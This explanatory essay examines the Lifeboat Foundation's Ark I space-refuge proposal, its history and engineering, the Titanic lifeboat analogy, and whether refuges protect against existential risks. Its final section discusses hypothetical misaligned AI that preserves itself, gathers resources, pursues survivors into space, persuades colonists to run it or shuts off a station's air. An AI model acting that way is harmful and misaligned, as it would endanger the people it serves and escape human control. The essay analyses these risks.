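# The Lifeboat Foundation's Ark I and space refuges as protection against existential risks, including AI

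## The Lifeboat Foundation and the design of Ark I

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit that tries to protect humanity from catastrophes, especially those that new technology might cause. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in Gardnerville, Nevada, in 2002. Ark I is the Foundation's proposal for a space station where 1,000 people could live permanently, even if Earth became uninhabitable. Nobody has built any part of it, and the proposal consists of text, dimensions and drawings on the Foundation's website.

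An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A refuge is a place meant to keep some people alive through a catastrophe that kills everyone else. A self-sustaining refuge can keep its people alive and its equipment working indefinitely without supplies from Earth, which is much harder than storing ten years of food.

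Misaligned AI here means an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and is capable enough to threaten humanity. Such a system need not be malicious. In *AIShield*, the Foundation's page on AI, Bach, Berleant and Potapov imagine a system that is told to eradicate malaria and eradicates all mammals to do so. They add that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it reach that goal. The Foundation hopes instead for Friendly AI, an older term for advanced AI designed to benefit people.

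### Klien and the Foundation's record

Klien had tried to start a new settlement before. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, an official biography, he worked for a maker of stock-analysis software until 1991, then retired on his stock-market gains and moved to Las Vegas. His libertarian politics led him to found the Atlantis Project, a plan for a city called Oceania in the Caribbean Sea, free of existing governments. He later sold his share of an online matchmaking service to Match.com and launched a web-hosting company. The Foundation says the attacks of 11 September 2001, together with his earlier experiences, led him to set it up.

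Klien was at first mainly concerned with terrorism. In Space N Stuff's *The Lifeboat Foundation* (2002), an interview on a space enthusiast's website, he cited a forecast that terrorists might release dangerous bioweapons within three years. He said his own plan, which would put people in orbit around 2020, would "be a close call". The plan already called for a station with 1,000 residents and 500 visitors, as it does now. Artificial intelligence does not come up in the interview.

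The Foundation's advisory boards now list more than 3,000 scientists, futurists and public figures, and have included several Nobel laureates and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled the Foundation for Bloomberg Businessweek in December 2011, it had raised over $500,000 and spent most of that on conferences and papers. Vance found it unclear how far along any of its projects was. Sonia Arrison, a writer who sat on one of its boards, described it as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". The Foundation has also published books, given an annual award (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton received it in 2023) and paid to launch high-altitude experiments for schools. In 2007 it absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that wanted to keep a disaster-proof record of human civilization on the Moon.

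The foundation received larger sums in cryptocurrency. Its *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013) put the fund at $500,000 after Brian Cartmell pledged 500 bitcoins. In *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, the cryptocurrency news site Protos counted over 1,100 bitcoins and about 190 ether received over the years. It also found that most recent donors looked like businesses buying a link on the foundation's website, including divorce lawyers and casinos.

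It is less clear where the coins went. In an earlier article, *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, Protos found almost nothing in the wallets the Foundation then listed, and no public proof that it had worked on its planetary shields or space habitats. The later article reports that the Foundation still held significant amounts. Both could be true, because the reporters traced coins through exchanges to other Foundation addresses, but neither article gives a current balance.

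Reports also conflict on whether the Foundation is a charity under American tax law. Protos reported that it had been on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list of automatic revocations since 2020 and had last filed paperwork in 2016. But Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization, a status that lets donors deduct their gifts, with a ruling date of August 2024. Both reports could be correct. An organization automatically loses its exemption if it files nothing for three consecutive years, and, according to the IRS's *Automatic exemption revocation for nonfiling*, its name stays on the list even after reinstatement. The Foundation therefore probably lost its exemption in 2020 and regained it in August 2024, though the reinstatement is inferred from the ruling date in a third-party directory.

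### Inside Ark I

In *Ark I*, Dickey, Doehring and Globus house the residents in four large wheels of 250 people each, connected by a bridge. The 500 visitors sleep in the bridge, which has no artificial gravity. The wheels spin, and their floors push the occupants inward, much as a car door pushes a passenger in a sharp turn. The occupants feel that push as weight.

Anyone can check the strength of the push. It equals the square of the rotation rate (in radians per second) times the radius. The designers specify a radius of 150 metres and 2.4427 turns a minute:

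- rotation rate: 2.4427 × 2π ÷ 60 ≈ 0.2558 radians per second
- acceleration at the rim: 0.2558² × 150 ≈ 9.8 m/s²

Gravity at the wheel's rim would equal Earth's, as the designers intend. They also want 0.7 of Earth gravity in the innermost rooms, which puts those rooms 105 metres from the axle and makes the inhabited part of the wheel about 45 metres deep. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction* describes nine floors in that space, or roughly five metres per floor, so the figures are consistent.

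Rotation can disorient people, and a slower spin needs a much larger wheel to produce the same gravity. At one turn a minute, Earth gravity requires a radius of 895 metres. Dickey and colleagues expect the effects at 150 metres to be unnoticeable, but they cite no test. Doehring, in *Space Habitats*, is more cautious, conceding that nobody had yet put artificial gravity into practice and that it might cause unforeseen health problems.

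The air in Ark I would be at one third of normal atmospheric pressure, which reduces the stress on the hull, and 60% of it would be oxygen. It would still be breathable, because breathing depends on the pressure of the oxygen alone. That would be 0.60 × ⅓, or 0.20 of an atmosphere, compared with 0.21 at sea level on Earth. Most of the rest is nitrogen, which the designers include to suppress fires. It would suppress them less well than on Earth, because Ark I's air would have about two parts of nitrogen to three of oxygen, while ordinary air has nearly four parts to one.

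Solar panels and four nuclear fission plants, one in the hub of each wheel, would supply power, and radiator panels would shed the waste heat. The designers propose shielding the station from space radiation with powerful magnetic fields or, using less energy, with ten tons of lunar or asteroid material over every square metre of hull. Chemical rockets would handle sudden manoeuvres, and ion or plasma engines, which push gently but use far less fuel, would handle long journeys. A fleet of supersonic craft called WaveRiders, each with 72 passenger seats, would connect the station with Earth. Bringing up the permanent residents alone would take 14 full flights.

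Ark I's first orbit would be 400 kilometres up, about the height of the International Space Station. Dickey and colleagues chose it for trade and tourism, and plan to move Ark I and its successors further out as the project progresses. They prefer orbit to the Moon or Mars partly because it would offer full gravity for growing children and supplies only hours away. They also count on constant sunlight, reasoning that orbit has no night, but a station at 400 kilometres circles Earth about every hour and a half and passes through the planet's shadow on most circuits. The reactors or batteries would have to supply power during those periods.

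Quick resupply is also an odd selling point for a refuge. Doehring himself says a habitat becomes truly self-sufficient only when people can make its most complicated components, including nuclear reactors, away from Earth. In the 2002 interview, Klien said spare parts would come from an early form of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, so Ark I would depend on a version of one of the technologies it is meant to guard against.

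The plan's most distinctive feature is how it divides the station. Each resident gets a room of about 7.5 by 7.5 metres, built from mass-produced corners, edges and panels. Every room holds its own pressure and can be sealed in an emergency, which makes it what the Foundation calls a "temporary lifeboat". Each wheel has its own reactor, thrusters and docking hatches, and would maintain its own ecosystem. The designers say a single wheel could survive indefinitely if the rest of the station were destroyed. Dividing the station this way is sensible protection against fires, punctures and collisions. The claim about ecosystems is much bolder, because 250 people would have to maintain by themselves the kind of self-sustaining system that the whole station is supposed to maintain with 1,000.

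A small population is also part of the security case. Dickey and colleagues argue that as powerful weapons reach individuals, people living among billions of strangers will face constant surveillance, whereas a couple of thousand people who trust one another could keep their privacy. The Lifeboat Foundation makes a similar argument in its *FAQ*, claiming that Earth would need security six million times as strict as a colony's to have the same chance of survival. The figure appears to come from dividing the world population at the time, about six billion, by 1,000 residents. This calculation treats danger as proportional to the number of people inside who might turn violent, and leaves out attacks from outside.

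### Which defence for which danger

In its FAQ, the Foundation goes through the dangers one at a time and backs a different response to each, rather than presenting Ark I as a solution to all of them.

| Danger | Response the Foundation supports |
|---|---|
| Engineered viruses and bacteria | BioShield, a proposed $100 billion programme of medical defences; no publication of dangerous genomes on US government websites |
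| Nanotechnology disasters | NanoShield, a proposed network to detect and stop hostile machines; space colonies; sealed bunkers on Earth |
| Antimatter bombs and particle accelerator accidents | Space colonies |
| Robotics and AI | Friendly AI |
| Asteroids | Telescope surveys and deflection |
| Nuclear weapons | Faster removal of old Soviet weapons |
| Global warming | Research, such as the monitoring of glaciers |

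The Lifeboat Foundation proposes space colonies as protection against dangers that could ruin the whole planet. One is grey goo, hypothetical self-copying microscopic machines that consume living matter. The Foundation uses the term for both accidents and deliberate attacks, and worries more about attacks. It also says a particle accelerator accident might create small black holes or turn Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. No shelter on Earth would protect anyone from the loss of the planet, so the argument for leaving is simple in that case, however likely or unlikely the accident is. The Foundation is less consistent about grey goo. It rejects a colony on the sea floor because the sea is part of the biosphere that the machines would eat, yet it supports bunkers on land.

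The FAQ's only policy statement on AI is a single sentence endorsing the Friendly AI proposal from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When the Foundation wrote this, it thought other dangers were more urgent. It expected advanced nanotechnology perhaps by 2020 and dangerous robotics no earlier than 2035.

Bach and colleagues go into more detail in *AIShield* but also conclude that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI. They describe three ways in which a highly capable system could do great harm: its makers could give it malevolent goals, it could have humanlike drives and rebel, or it could pursue a well-meant goal with disastrous side effects. They call the last the most important, although elsewhere on the page they want the main effort to go into stopping people who would build malevolent systems on purpose. They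 do not list a space colony among their remedies, which include designing AI with empathy, granting it equal rights so that it will be more inclined to respect ours, and checking advanced systems regularly for signs of self-awareness.

The Lifeboat Foundation's more recent *AI Doom Calculator*, an interactive page, similarly presents aligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability that does what people want) as a way to solve the other existential risks. It compares a pause in AI development with open development. For a pause, the settings shown are 12 secret laboratories, each with a 38% chance of causing doom, which gives a 99.7% chance of disaster. The arithmetic, 1 − 0.62¹², is correct if the laboratories fail independently, but the result is only as reliable as the 38% figure entered for each laboratory.

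Ark I was therefore a fallback in case Friendly AI failed, rather than the Foundation's main answer to AI. The mission statement names robotics and AI among the technologies that humanity must survive, and lists self-sustaining space colonies "in case the other defensive strategies fail".

The Foundation's categories also overlap. One disaster in *AIShield* is a takeover by intelligent microscopic machines, a form of grey goo. By the FAQ's reasoning, the defense would be colonies because this is a nanotechnology threat, and Friendly AI because it is also an AI threat. Bach and colleagues admit they do not know how to guard against it.

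## The case for a refuge in space and the Titanic comparison

The *Titanic* carried 20 boats when it sank in the North Atlantic on 15 April 1912. Fourteen were lifeboats for 65 people each, two were emergency boats for 40, and four were collapsible boats for 47. Together they had room for 1,178 people, according to the *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry. The inquiry counted 2,201 people aboard, so more than 1,000 would have had no place even if every boat had been full. Only 711 people survived.

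In 1914 an international conference in London drew up a convention on safety at sea. Marine Review (1914) reported that the convention barred ships from carrying more people, at any point in a voyage, than their lifeboats and rafts could hold. The First World War kept it from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* explains that Britain backed the rule with a Merchant Shipping Act in 1914.

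The parallel with space refuges is easy to draw because everyone alive is on one ship with no lifeboats. But the Lifeboat Foundation does not say that it took its name from the *Titanic*. Klien did not mention the ship in his 2002 interview, and neither does the Foundation's *What Is the Lifeboat, Anyway?*, an essay about the metaphor written with the help of AI tools. The comparison comes from the Foundation's blog in 2012, the centenary of the sinking. *Party Like It's 1912…* called the disaster "a touchstone" and the lifeboat angle "obvious". In a longer post that year, Clark Matthews used three shipwreck films to discuss existential risk, and drew from Alfred Hitchcock's *Lifeboat* the lesson that people should live so that they never end up in a lifeboat.

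### Would more boats have helped?

More lifeboats on the Titanic would probably not have saved many more people. 99% Invisible's *The Titanic's Best Lifeboat*, a podcast episode built on interviews with maritime historians, explains that shipbuilders then intended the ship to be its own lifeboat. They expected watertight compartments to keep a damaged liner afloat for hours while its radio summoned help along a busy sea lane and its boats ferried passengers to the rescuing ship. On the night of the sinking, the radio operator of the nearest ship, the *Californian*, had gone to bed.

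Officials had long doubted that lifeboats were useful in mid-ocean. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry noted that in 1886 a committee of the Board of Trade, the British department that regulated shipping, had concluded that boats would do little to save lives on large ocean steamers. Sir Alfred Chalmers, who had advised the Board, still defended its rules after the Titanic sank. *The Titanic Inquiry* (West Coast Times, 1912) reported his view that a crew could rapidly handle at most 16 boats. His successor told the same inquiry that the ship should have had at least 26.

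The crew did not fill the boats they had. The 18 boats they lowered had room for 1,084 people, but the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry estimated that 652 survivors left the ship in them, so about two in five places were empty. One boat with room for 40 people left with 12. The first boat left more than an hour after the collision, and many passengers still thought the ship safer than a small boat hanging 65 feet above the water. Some women would not leave their husbands, and some officers feared that a full boat would buckle. The inquiry concluded that better organisation might have saved more lives.

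The crew also ran short of time, and two of the collapsible boats floated off as the ship went down, before the crew could launch them properly. Mike Brady, a historian interviewed by 99% Invisible, doubts that anyone could have launched 40 or 50 boats in about an hour. According to the episode, a better-trained crew might have launched a handful more.

Ark I would avoid the problem of boarding late, because its 1,000 residents would already live there when disaster struck. But the *Titanic* had lifeboat places for just over half the people aboard, and the 1914 rule required a place for everyone, while Ark I would have room for only about one person in eight million. Because it could save so few people, the case for it rests on keeping the species going.

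The comparison also depends on the danger staying with the ship, as it did with the *Titanic*. The sea was unusually calm that night, so people in an open boat were fairly safe while those in the freezing water died. When the *Clallam*, a small steamer, was caught in heavy seas off British Columbia, the storm was more dangerous to its lifeboats than to the ship. The men put the women and children into the three lifeboats. Two tipped over during lowering and the third capsized, and everyone in them died. Rescuers reached most of the men the next morning, still aboard the ship.

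### A formula for the benefit

Three quantities determine how much a refuge helps. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, r the chance that a self-sustaining refuge exists by then, and q the chance that the catastrophe destroys the refuge too. Humanity survives the catastrophe only if the refuge is ready and the catastrophe spares it, which has a probability of r × (1 − q). So:

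- extinction risk with a refuge programme = p × (1 − r × (1 − q))
- risk that the programme removes = p × r × (1 − q)

If p is 10%, r is 50% and q is 20%, the chance that a refuge exists and survives is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The programme then lowers extinction risk by four percentage points, from 10% to 6% (10% × 0.6).

These values are illustrative, and the 50% for r is generous for something nobody has started to build. The 10% for p is more plausible than it looks. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, cites a survey of experts at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes that suggested a 19% chance of human extinction within a century. That figure reflects opinion, and no one has a track record in forecasting extinction.

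The three terms multiply, so a large p cannot make up for a refuge that is late or badly placed. If q rises from 20% to 60%, the benefit halves to two percentage points. If q is 100%, the benefit is zero, however well the refuge is built.

Supporters have a good argument that cutting extinction risk by four points is worth the trouble. Jebari, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, draws on Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, who argued in the 1980s that a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99%, because it also prevents every later generation. If humanity lasted ten million years, roughly the span of a successful mammal species, trillions of people might still be born. Anyone who gives those lives even modest weight will value the reduction highly. Those who think that only people already alive matter will value it much less, since nearly all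 of those people would die either way.

### Which dangers would reach a refuge

Each danger has its own p and q. The problem for supporters is correlated risk, meaning a danger that is likely to destroy the other settlements if it destroys one.

**Pandemics.** A virus cannot cross a vacuum by itself, so q is low for a refuge with no visitors. It is higher for Ark I, because a third of the people aboard a full station would be visitors. Jebari describes the pathogen that would be most dangerous in this situation, one that is airborne, usually fatal, and infectious long before its carriers feel ill. Someone could bring it aboard before anyone knew there was an epidemic. He therefore wants refuges to be occupied at all times and newcomers to spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. Ark I would be continuously occupied, but the tourism meant to help pay for it would make quarantine much harder.

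**Nuclear war.** Fallout and sunlight-blocking soot would stay in the atmosphere, well below the station. But a station at 400 kilometres is within range of anti-satellite missiles, and a government at war might fire on it if the enemy owned it or seemed to be using it. Distance would lower q considerably. But p is probably small here as well, because it counts only a war that leaves no survivors on Earth.

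Asteroids are the best case for leaving Earth. An asteroid that hits Earth cannot also hit Mars, and nobody is aiming it, so q is close to zero for a distant settlement. A station in low orbit would be less secure, because a very large impact could throw debris up to its height. The case is weaker on p, because impacts big enough to kill everyone are extremely rare, and telescopes can find a large asteroid in time for people to try to deflect it.

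**Grey goo.** Self-copying machines released by accident would consume the biosphere and then run out of material, so q would be low unless a supply craft carried some of them up. The Lifeboat Foundation compares deliberate release to the writing of computer viruses, which people have created by the thousand even though they are useless and destructive. A hobbyist who wanted only to wreck Earth might leave the colonies alone, but someone who wanted to kill everyone would try to reach them. Ark I could also have its own accident if it made spare parts with nanotechnology, as Klien proposed.

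So q is low for dangers that don't target anyone and are confined to one planet. It is higher when the refuge has frequent traffic with Earth or when someone wants to kill its residents. For Ark I, q would be highest in the early years, while it is in low orbit.

### Backups on the Moon and Mars

William Burrows, a journalist, and Robert Shapiro, a biochemist, both at New York University, made the case for a refuge before the Lifeboat Foundation existed. The Independent traces their Alliance to Rescue Civilization to a 1999 essay in *Ad Astra* magazine in which they argued that humanity needed to save a copy of itself. In *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization*, Burrows (2001) presented the idea to a space manufacturing conference as a long-range strategy for protecting mankind.

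The New York Times' *Life After Earth* (2006) described the Alliance's planned station on the Moon, which would hold DNA samples of all life on Earth and a compendium of human knowledge. Its crew would have frozen eggs and sperm so that a small group could repopulate the planet. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* adds that the Alliance hoped to use the momentum of President George W. Bush's plan to return to the Moon.

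Burrows and Shapiro wanted to give lunar exploration a better purpose. Centauri Dreams' *Darwin and Luna* (2007) quotes a newspaper article in which Burrows asked whether such an expensive and dangerous undertaking was worth it. His answer was "an unequivocal yes", but he said that adventure was not the compelling reason. Shapiro presented the lunar base as a way to extend homeland security from protecting one country to preserving civilization. He conceded that it would take many years of investment, more than any one administration could provide.

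The archive and the crew serve different purposes. *A lunar backup record of humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes that early space settlements store a record of human activity, sent from Earth by laser, to help settlers rebuild after a collapse. Such a record could also be valuable after a disaster that left a few million people alive on Earth without their libraries or universities. The formula excludes that benefit because p covers only catastrophes with no survivors on Earth, in which only the crew could prevent extinction.

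Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has made the best-known version of the argument. He wants a city on Mars as a backup in case war, an asteroid impact or a general collapse ends civilization on Earth, and his test is whether the city would survive if the supply ships stopped coming. That is the right test, since a colony that depends on Earth would not survive such a catastrophe. Mars also does better than low orbit on q, because the voyage of eight or nine months, which Jebari lists among the hazards of a Mars colony, would also serve as a long quarantine. It is much less clear whether distance would help against misaligned AI, as the AI researcher Demis Hassabis pointed out to Musk.

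### Dangers nobody has thought of

Considering dangers one by one misses those nobody has foreseen. Jebari calls an unforeseen event that could end humanity a "black swan extinction event", borrowing the economist Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact surprises. Nobody can put a probability on such an event or design a specific defence against it. Jebari turns to safety engineers, who expect complex systems to fail in ways they have not predicted.

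One way to prevent a disaster is to build several barriers, each sufficient by itself. The failure of one should not cause another to fail, and they should differ as much as possible so that the same threat does not break them all. Jebari's examples include lifeboats and the medieval fortress, which had a moat, then high walls, then boiling oil. A refuge is such a barrier, and it could protect against a danger that its builders never imagined.

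I find no better argument for refuges in general.

It does not apply only to space, though. The refuge has to be independent, and Jebari prefers sealed, permanently staffed underground shelters, which he expects to be far cheaper. The value of q is also unknown for an unknown danger. Physical separation should help against many such dangers, but nobody can say how many.

### "Six million times" the security

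The remaining argument concerns people who would destroy the world on purpose. In *Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space*, Curreri, who worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, estimates this risk by imagining that some people have a red button that kills everyone in their habitat. The yearly risk is the number of people with a button times the chance that any one of them presses it. For that chance he uses the rate of murder-suicide, about 2.5 per million people per year. With ten button-holders in the 1950s, the risk was 1 in 40,000 a year. With 1,000, his rough guess for 2010, it is 1 in 400. If the number of button-holders keeps growing at that pace, the yearly risk passes 1 in 10 around 2060.

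Curreri's remedy is to spread people over several independent habitats. With three habitats and three attackers who press their buttons, he puts the chance of losing all three habitats at 1 in 10. This is too low, because his formula treats every possible split of attackers between habitats as equally likely, including all three in one place. If each attacker is equally likely to live in any habitat, the chance is 6 in 27, or about 22%.

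The error matters far more in his most striking result, that a billion people, each with a button, living in 150 habitats would face a yearly extinction risk of one in half a million. He expects 2,334 attackers a year. If they were scattered at random, they would average almost 16 per habitat and would almost certainly destroy every habitat. Extra habitats help when there are few attackers, but they can't protect a society in which everyone has a button.

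The same arithmetic reproduces the Foundation's figure of six million. At Curreri's rate, six billion people would produce 15,000 attackers a year, and 1,000 residents would produce one every 400 years. The figure is a reasonable comparison of how many attackers live inside each place. Klien's plans to screen passengers and psychologically test people with access to dangerous technology might widen the gap.

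The factor of six million is a poor measure of safety, because killing 1,000 people in a sealed hull is much easier than killing everyone on Earth. A fire or a sabotaged air supply might do it, so a far larger share of residents than of people on Earth would have the means to kill everyone around them. Ark I's sealed rooms and separate wheels would help, but they would not restore the factor of six million.

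The ratio also leaves out everyone who stays on Earth. Curreri counts habitats as independent only if a disaster in one does not significantly affect the others, which amounts to setting q near zero. If attackers on Earth can reach the colony, its residents are in danger from billions of people as well as from their neighbours. The Lifeboat Foundation supports its claim by pointing out that Israel can secure an airliner's cabin more easily than a whole country. But screening passengers protects an airliner from hijackers, not from a missile fired from the ground.

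## Whether misaligned AI would follow people into space

Unlike an asteroid, a capable AI system might pursue survivors into space. Critics raised this problem almost as soon as the Lifeboat Foundation appeared. On 18 February 2002 Michael Dickey (2002) posted the Foundation's introductory text to a mailing list of extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits. The text listed "uncontrollable AI" among the things that could end all life on Earth. But its forecast assigned 50% to terrorism, 25% to laboratory accidents and 25% to malfunctioning anti-terrorism systems, with no separate share for AI.

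Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that he thought a refuge would not help with the main problem, coming to terms with an intelligence greater than ours. He said it might let a small crew survive military nanotechnology or engineered viruses, giving humanity a second chance to develop such an intelligence. He had wanted "survival stations" of this kind for years, but considered them a very expensive way to improve the odds slightly.

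Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, objected that "all the possibilities of disaster go with you" and that building colonies would distract people from facing the problem. Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), who quoted her message in his reply, said nobody had to choose between a colony and other precautions. He thought the project might even alert people to the dangers and lead some to donate to the Singularity Institute. Anders Sandberg (2002) added that if one person built colonies while another built defences against nanotechnology, humanity would have two very different ways to avoid extinction. He expected to work on the defences himself.

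Those are good answers to the charge of distraction, but they do not show that a colony would escape AI. On 21 February, Atkins (2002) accepted that distance would help against a nuclear war or an asteroid, but argued that colonists would depend on advanced technology, which might develop as fast in space as on Earth, or faster. She wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human abilities, "will travel faster than your colony will and reach further".

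The objection came up again in 2005, when Klien invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join the Foundation's scientific advisory board. Aaronson published his refusal in *Missing the boat* (2005). He considered grey goo unlikely and doubted that anyone could tell which precautions would reduce such a remote risk and which would increase it. A reader commented that it was silly to hope to escape intelligent robots by spaceship, because they "would easily chase you down" or persuade people not to leave.

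The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He says that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect other planets if they affect one, but that the risk from unaligned artificial general intelligence is "almost completely correlated". This means that q in the formula is close to 100%.

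### What Hassabis told Musk

The most famous version of the objection comes from a 2012 lunch at SpaceX between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Published accounts differ on what Hassabis said.

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract in TIME from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes Musk listing the disasters that settlers on Mars might survive. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. In this account, nobody mentions that AI could follow the settlers to Mars.

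*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account, reports that Hassabis replied that the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy humanity on Mars too. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind whose fund had also backed SpaceX, gives a blunter version of the reply, quoted in UnHerd (2025): "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars".

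Musk falls silent in all three accounts, but AI plays a different role in each. In the first, it is an extra reason to leave Earth. In the second, it is a condition on the plan, and in the third, it is the reason the plan cannot work. Thiel's wording is the bluntest but the least reliable, because he was telling the story 13 years later and Metz and colleagues describe a lunch for two, which suggests he was not there.

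Musk continued to see Mars as protection against AI. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*, which summarizes a Vanity Fair profile by Maureen Dowd, reports that he wanted a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. A bolt-hole would be useless if AI always followed people there, so he must have thought it might not. In 2023 he was still talking to Isaacson about the time left to build a Mars colony before AI destroyed civilization on Earth.

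Thiel says Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024. He describes a worry that the American government and "woke AI" would follow the settlers, which would spoil a political experiment but not kill anyone. UnHerd reports that Musk told Fox News in May 2025 that settling Mars was essential to civilization's long-term survival.

### How AI could reach a colony

AI is software, so its quickest route to people in space is a radio link. A signal takes about a thousandth of a second to reach a station 400 kilometres up, and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Sending a whole AI model would take longer, but not long enough to protect anyone. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, is eight trillion bits, which a link of ten megabits per second would carry in a little over nine days.

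A transmitted model would still need a powerful computer at the colony and someone to load it, which is the forum post's main reply to Ord. But a colony of 1,000 people would probably get much of its software from Earth, so a routine update might be enough to install the model. A superintelligent system might also persuade the colonists to run it.

Refusing every signal from Earth would not protect Ark I if the settlers had brought the AI with them. The residents would have strong reason to automate, because they would have to run reactors, ecosystems and eventually factories with a workforce the size of a large school. If they used the same models as people on Earth, any fault in the models' goals would already be aboard, and a misaligned system that controlled the air supply could kill the residents by shutting it off.

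AI hardware is also moving into orbit for commercial reasons. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centres, and Google announced plans for two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips. A few chips in orbit pose no threat, but if the industry grows, a station in low orbit could end up near large AI data centres.

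An AI could also send spacecraft. A commenter on the forum post points out that an automated killer probe is much easier to send than a colony, since it needs no air, food or living space. The post's author replies that colonists could see an attack coming, and that most scholars of the balance between attack and defence think it tends to favour the defender. Another commenter cites an estimate that beyond about one light-second, or 300,000 kilometres, lasers are ineffective against a target that can react. Ark I's first orbit is well within that range, unlike Mars.

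The argument about defenders is weak here because it comes from the study of wars between human states. An AI that had just defeated eight billion people could use Earth's industry against a colony of 1,000 people who had only what they had brought with them.

Finally, the AI could do nothing and let a colony that still depends on Earth run out of supplies. In the formula, this failure lowers r because such a colony was never self-sustaining.

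Another comment on the forum post suggests that a colony needn't be fully independent, because it could live off its stores until Earth was safe and then return. That might work after a nuclear winter or a pandemic, which end, but a misaligned AI that had taken over Earth would probably still be there.

### Whether it would bother

The commenter who raised the possibility of killer probes also thought it very unlikely that all misaligned AIs would hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. The forum post's author agrees, and thinks an AI would need strange motives to attack hermit settlements elsewhere in the solar system.

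The drive to gather resources that Bach and colleagues describe would be enough to make an AI follow people into space, even if it did not hate them, because most of the solar system's resources are not on Earth. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted more energy would have good reason to build in space, where a colony would be using sunlight and materials that the AI could use. The colonists might also build a rival AI, which would give the first one a reason to act against them early.

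The forum's commenter asks why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. If it left them alone, some people would survive on Earth and humanity wouldn't need the colony to avoid extinction. An AI that did kill them, perhaps to use every available resource for computing, could go to Pluto for the same reason.

This seems to me the best argument against space refuges as protection from AI, but it has one gap. An AI could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its work there and never expand further. In that case, people on Mars might survive even though people on a remote island would die.

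The size of that gap depends on whether advanced AI would tend to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's theory that a rational AI would stay at home because the urge to conquer space comes from a human desire for prestige. The paper accepts this account of human motives but rejects the conclusion, because what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that aimed to preserve knowledge or keep its options open could have good reason to send out probes. The same reasoning applies to an AI seeking energy. Some systems might stay on Earth, but people designing a refuge can't rely on that.

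### Ten settlements instead of one

The forum post's argument is stronger for many colonies than for one. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction. Some of those groups would cut off contact and enforce the ban. The author concedes that this would be hard, since even totalitarian states could not stop people from listening to foreign radio, but only a few settlements would have to succeed.

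Suppose there are ten settlements and each has a 5% chance of surviving a misaligned AI. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all survive or die together, it is still 5%. Ord's "almost completely correlated" implies a chance near the lower figure. The settlements would all face the same opponent, and whatever worked against one would probably work against the next.

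Isolation could reduce that correlation, particularly for attacks by radio. It would help less against spacecraft, and not at all against an AI that was already aboard. The post suggests that isolated worlds might protect themselves with their own superintelligent systems, but each world would then have to solve the alignment problem that Earth failed to solve. It also suggests that some might give up modern technology, but another commenter points out that people probably can't live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's.

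Ark I, a single station with regular traffic from Earth, would get little from any of this.

### Garrett's "great filter"

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks that living on several planets would help protect a civilization from AI. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, and one possible explanation is a "great filter", a barrier that stops almost all life from reaching the stage where others could detect it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that this barrier is AI, which civilizations develop before they have settled a second planet.

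He supports this with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy are sending radio signals at any one time. He multiplies the astronomical terms, which come to about 0.1, by an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that life, intelligence and technology arise, and then by the number of years a civilization keeps transmitting. If AI ends most civilizations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting at once, so it is not surprising that nobody has detected them.

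The idea is consistent with the galaxy's silence, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his 0.1. With those values, the galaxy would be silent even if AI were harmless.

Garrett argues that settling several planets would weaken the threat because people and AI would no longer share one place. If AI destroyed one outpost, people on the others could learn from the failure, and people could test advanced AI on an isolated world without endangering everyone. Both benefits depend on the AI staying where it is. Yet later in the paper Garrett says that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. If so, an AI that won a conflict on one planet would be better equipped to reach the next planet than the people who had fled there.

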